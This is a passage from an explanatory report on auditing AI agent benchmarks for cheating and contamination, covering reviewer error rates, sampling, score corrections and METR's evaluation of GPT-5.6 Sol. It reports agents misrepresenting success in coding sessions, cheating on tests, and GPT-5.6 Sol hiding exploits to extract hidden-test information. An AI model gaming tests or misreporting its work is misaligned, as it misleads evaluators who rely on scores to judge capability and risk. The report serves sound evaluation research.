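The first row uses CAISI's rate on Cybench, and the last uses Dreadnode's baseline rate of attempts. The middle row uses a plausible rate for some kinds of misconduct in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If newer models do cheat less, a larger share of the flags will be wrong even if the reviewers stay as accurate.

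A second reviewer can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers with these error rates made independent mistakes, requiring both to flag a run would leave 192 real catches and 98 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the flags would be correct. In practice, the reviewers will often make the same mistakes. Hall and Thompson quote a warning from METR that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used as a reviewer, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript. Two reviewers with that tendency would probably accept the same bad excuses.

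The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest runs the evaluator uses to measure it. An agent that struggles with a task may edit files near the tests, try odd workarounds and then fail, without cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore measures false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes, and finds that a more capable reviewer is better at telling hacking from failure. A rate measured mostly on successful runs could be far too low for a benchmark that agents usually fail.

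Hall and Thompson think that AI reviewers are unsuitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second claim needs a qualification when misconduct is rare. If a reviewer flags a share *F* of all runs, catches a share *d* of the contaminated ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones, the estimated contamination rate is

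(*F* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, *F* is 11.76%, and the formula correctly gives (0.1176 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 2%. But if the evaluator thought *f* was 9%, the estimate would be 3.1%, and at 11% it would be 0.9%. Measuring *f* on 200 clean transcripts would leave a standard error of about two percentage points, larger than the difference between *F* and *f*. Unless the evaluator can test the reviewer on thousands of clean transcripts, it is safer to have people check a random sample of the flags and count the real cases.

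### What a clean sample can rule out

An evaluator who reads a random sample of 100 transcripts and finds no contamination cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a contamination rate near 3%, or almost 300 runs in 10,000. If 2.95% of all runs were contaminated, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be 0.9705^100, or about 5%. Lowering this upper limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 clean transcripts.

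This calculation assumes the reader never misses a shortcut. If the reader catches only half of them, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

An audit for contamination should concentrate on runs that passed. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 runs passed and that all 200 contaminated runs are among them. A random sample of 100 from all the runs has an 87% chance of including at least one contaminated run, while a random sample of 100 passes has a 99.4% chance. When AISI's staff read transcripts by hand in their review of 6,390 runs, they chose failed runs from ten tasks, which made sense for finding software faults and refusals but would suit a contamination audit less well.

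AISI also ran quick checks on every transcript. In one, it searched for runs with fewer than two messages from the agent, which would have suggested a correct guess or a broken grader, and found none. For future reviews, AISI recommends a written protocol with a sampling procedure that puts a statistical limit on how common a problem could be.

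## From a finding to a corrected score

After reviewers identify the contaminated runs, the evaluator still has to decide what score to publish. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once each and passes 150, and the audit finds contamination in 30 of the passes.

| Choice | Calculation | Score | What it assumes about the 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the passes alone | 150/200 | 75% | The agent would have solved all of them honestly |
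| Count them as failures | 120/200 | 60% | It would have solved none |
| Drop them | 120/170 | 70.6% | It would have solved 70.6%, the same share as of the other 170 |
| Rerun them clean, with 12 passes | 132/200 | 66% | The rerun differs from the first run only in lacking the leak |
| Report two scores | 120/200 and 150/200 | 60% and 75% | It would have solved somewhere between none and all |
| Withdraw the benchmark | None | None | No correction would produce a score worth using |

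The choice can also change a ranking. A rival with 130 passes, all legitimate, scores 65%. It trails the first agent if the evaluator still counts the 30 passes, leads if the evaluator treats them as failures, and is about level after the rerun. Evaluators should therefore choose the rule before they see any scores and apply it to every agent.

### Dropping runs or repeating them

Dropping the contaminated runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is often wrong. Agents may take shortcuts mainly on tasks they find hard, in which case dropping those tasks makes the test easier. In the example, the agent solved only 40% of the 30 contaminated tasks when it couldn't take shortcuts, so dropping them overstates its score by 4.6 points. Dropping runs also leaves each agent with a different set of tasks. It does less harm when the agent has attempted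 every task several times, because the clean attempts at a task can replace the contaminated one.

A clean rerun is usually the best choice because it replaces a guess about the 30 tasks with a measurement. The measurement is a little noisy. If the agent has a 40% chance of solving each task, the number it solves will typically vary by about 2.7 between reruns, or 1.3 points on the whole score. Averaging several reruns would reduce this variation.

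The evaluator should also rerun contaminated runs that failed, because a misleading leak can make an agent fail. Rerunning only the passes can lower the score but never raise it. If 10 of the 50 failures were contaminated and the agent solved two of those tasks in the rerun, the corrected score would be 67%.

Evaluators can correct a score only if they can tell which runs were contaminated and can create clean conditions. Neither is possible when a model has memorized the answers, which is why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified instead of correcting its scores. But withdrawing a benchmark ends the comparison with older models.

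### When 60% and 75% are not the limits

The agent's honest score lies between 60% and 75% only if the audit caught every contaminated pass and every unflagged result is correct. False alarms make the 60% figure too low. Missed cases are worse, because the honest score may then be below 60%.

| Errors in the audit | Contaminated passes | Score if they count as failures | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
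| None | 30 | 60.0% | 70.6% |
| 5 false alarms | 25 | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| 10 missed cases | 40 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Both | 35 | 57.5% | 69.7% |

False alarms also lower the score slightly in a rerun, because the agent may fail a task it had passed honestly. If the agent solves such tasks 90% of the time, five false alarms would lower its score by half a task on average, or 0.25 points.

To estimate how many cases the reviewing model missed, people have to read some of the runs it cleared. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends this. It also advises keeping the model's verdicts from the readers and repeating the validation whenever evaluators change the reviewing model. If people read 40 of the 120 unflagged passes and found two contaminated ones, the best estimate would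 be six among all 120, and the lower figure would fall to 57%. With only 120 such runs, it would be safer to read them all.

The upper figure depends on how many failures were scored wrongly. If the oracle wrongly rejected six honest solutions, the agent's true score could be as high as 78%. Such errors can change a score more than contamination does. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including database errors, ambiguous instructions and reference answers that broke the airline's own policy. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They checked each fault by hand, but they had begun their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, so some of the increase could come from removing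 hard tasks.

### Penalties and estimates of ability

Counting contaminated passes as failures keeps an agent from gaining by breaking the rules. CAISI wants evaluators to enforce their rules for this reason. It suggests finding and discarding the offending runs if violations are rare, and adding a judging model that automatically fails such runs if violations are common.

When violations are rare, counting contaminated passes as failures gives nearly the same score as dropping them. With two contaminated passes instead of 30, the example agent would score 74.0% under the first method and 74.7% under the second. With 30, the difference is more than ten points. If an evaluator drops contaminated runs for one model but counts them as failures for another because the second cheats more often, the two scores are no longer comparable.

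The objection to the penalty is that it combines honesty and ability in one number. The example agent could solve at least 12 of the 30 tasks, but the penalised score treats it as unable to solve any of them. Dreadnode's study suggests that this happens in practice, because GPT-5.4 passed far more tasks cleanly once the prompt forbade cheating. METR (2026) believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats, so rewording an instruction could also raise a model's penalised score without making it more capable.

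Some people would instead count every pass, on what Kirgis and colleagues call the "a win is a win" principle. They would argue that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown that it can succeed. Kirgis and colleagues object that benchmarks are meant to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and that a success may not survive a small change in the environment. This objection is convincing for a copied answer but weaker when the shortcut itself took skill. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. Scoring this as a plain "fail" discards evidence of hacking ability, even though the exploits don't show that the model could do the task.

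The evaluator can avoid both problems by publishing the score from clean runs and the rate of cheating separately. Readers can then use the score to judge what the agent can do, and both figures to judge whether it is trustworthy.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Underrating a model that cheats does limited harm on a leaderboard, but it matters much more when the score is supposed to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model scores 65% or more on a test of dangerous skills. The example agent scored 66% without any leak, but the penalty would give it 60%, so its developer would not have to add safeguards because the agent cheated.

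To assess risk, an evaluator needs an upper limit on ability, but counting contaminated runs as failures gives a lower limit. When METR assessed the risks from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it tried to put an upper limit on the capabilities that OpenAI might reach in the next six months, and then asked whether those would be enough to cause serious harm.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how far apart the limits can be. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

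| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer reports that the standard method put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the attempts as successes multiplied the estimate by more than 23. This gap is much larger than the one between 60% and 75% because a time horizon depends heavily on the few longest tasks, and METR had no data for several of these after discarding the attempts. An estimate of 270 hours is also far beyond the longest task in the test, so it shows little except that the model passed nearly every task.

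METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is weaker than a measured upper limit would have been. The trend cannot show whether this model departs from it, and the other benchmarks may have had the same problem with cheating.

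Rerunning the contaminated tasks with the loopholes closed would have been more informative. Reruns take time, though, and AISI, which cites this case, warns that pressure to keep pace with new releases may prevent outside evaluators from doing enough checking.

### What a reader needs in order to check a score

A reader who sees only "66%" cannot tell whether it is a raw score, a penalised one or the result of a rerun. The evaluator should publish the number of contaminated runs and the rule for scoring them, so that readers can recalculate the score under a different rule. Readers also need to know what the agent could access, which oracle produced the verdicts, and who checked for contamination and how thoroughly.

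Two official documents cover parts of this: CAISI's 2025 set of practices, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice*. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

| What the reader needs | CAISI | The Network |
|---|---|---|
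| Access rules | Share the configuration; benchmark developers should specify internet access and rules | Record all settings |
| Oracle version and hashes | Not mentioned separately | Record the scoring configuration and the code's commit hash |
| Share of transcripts reviewed | No figure requested | No figure requested |
| Review method and error rates | Share the method | Check AI reviewers against human labels on a representative sample |
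| Who did the audit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Treatment of contaminated runs | Discard if rare, fail if common | Decide whether to rerun the affected part, and record what was done |

The Network's list is more exact than CAISI's, but it mostly covers what evaluators should keep, while CAISI's covers what they should share. A commit hash identifies one version of a project's code but not test data stored elsewhere or the libraries installed at the time of the run, so it can't replace a full manifest. The Network also excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to agents too. It advises evaluators to read failed and anomalous runs in particular, but a contamination audit should concentrate on passing runs.

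For agents, the Network refers evaluators to other guidance, including NIST AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of that document in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The Network's guide still linked to the draft in July. The draft is voluntary, covers both language models and agents, and has a section on analysing and reporting results. The guide by Dubois and colleagues is probably the most specific official help with reviewing agents' transcripts. It explains how to measure a reviewer's errors but not how to correct a score for them.

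Evaluators leave out error rates more often than any other item. AISI, for example, calls its cheating rates lower bounds but does not state how many cases its monitor misses, so readers cannot tell how much higher the true rates might be.

Neither document says enough about the auditor's independence. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and that it understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on such information. Readers can take these limits into account only because METR disclosed them, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

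Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders repeat the audit. According to CAISI, the public logs of SWE-bench submissions allowed people to check afterward how much the version-history leak had affected the leaderboard. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs with every new model and benchmark by default. But a transcript of a successful run often contains the solution, so publishing it may contaminate later evaluations. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for only a representative subset of tasks, while Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to the logs.
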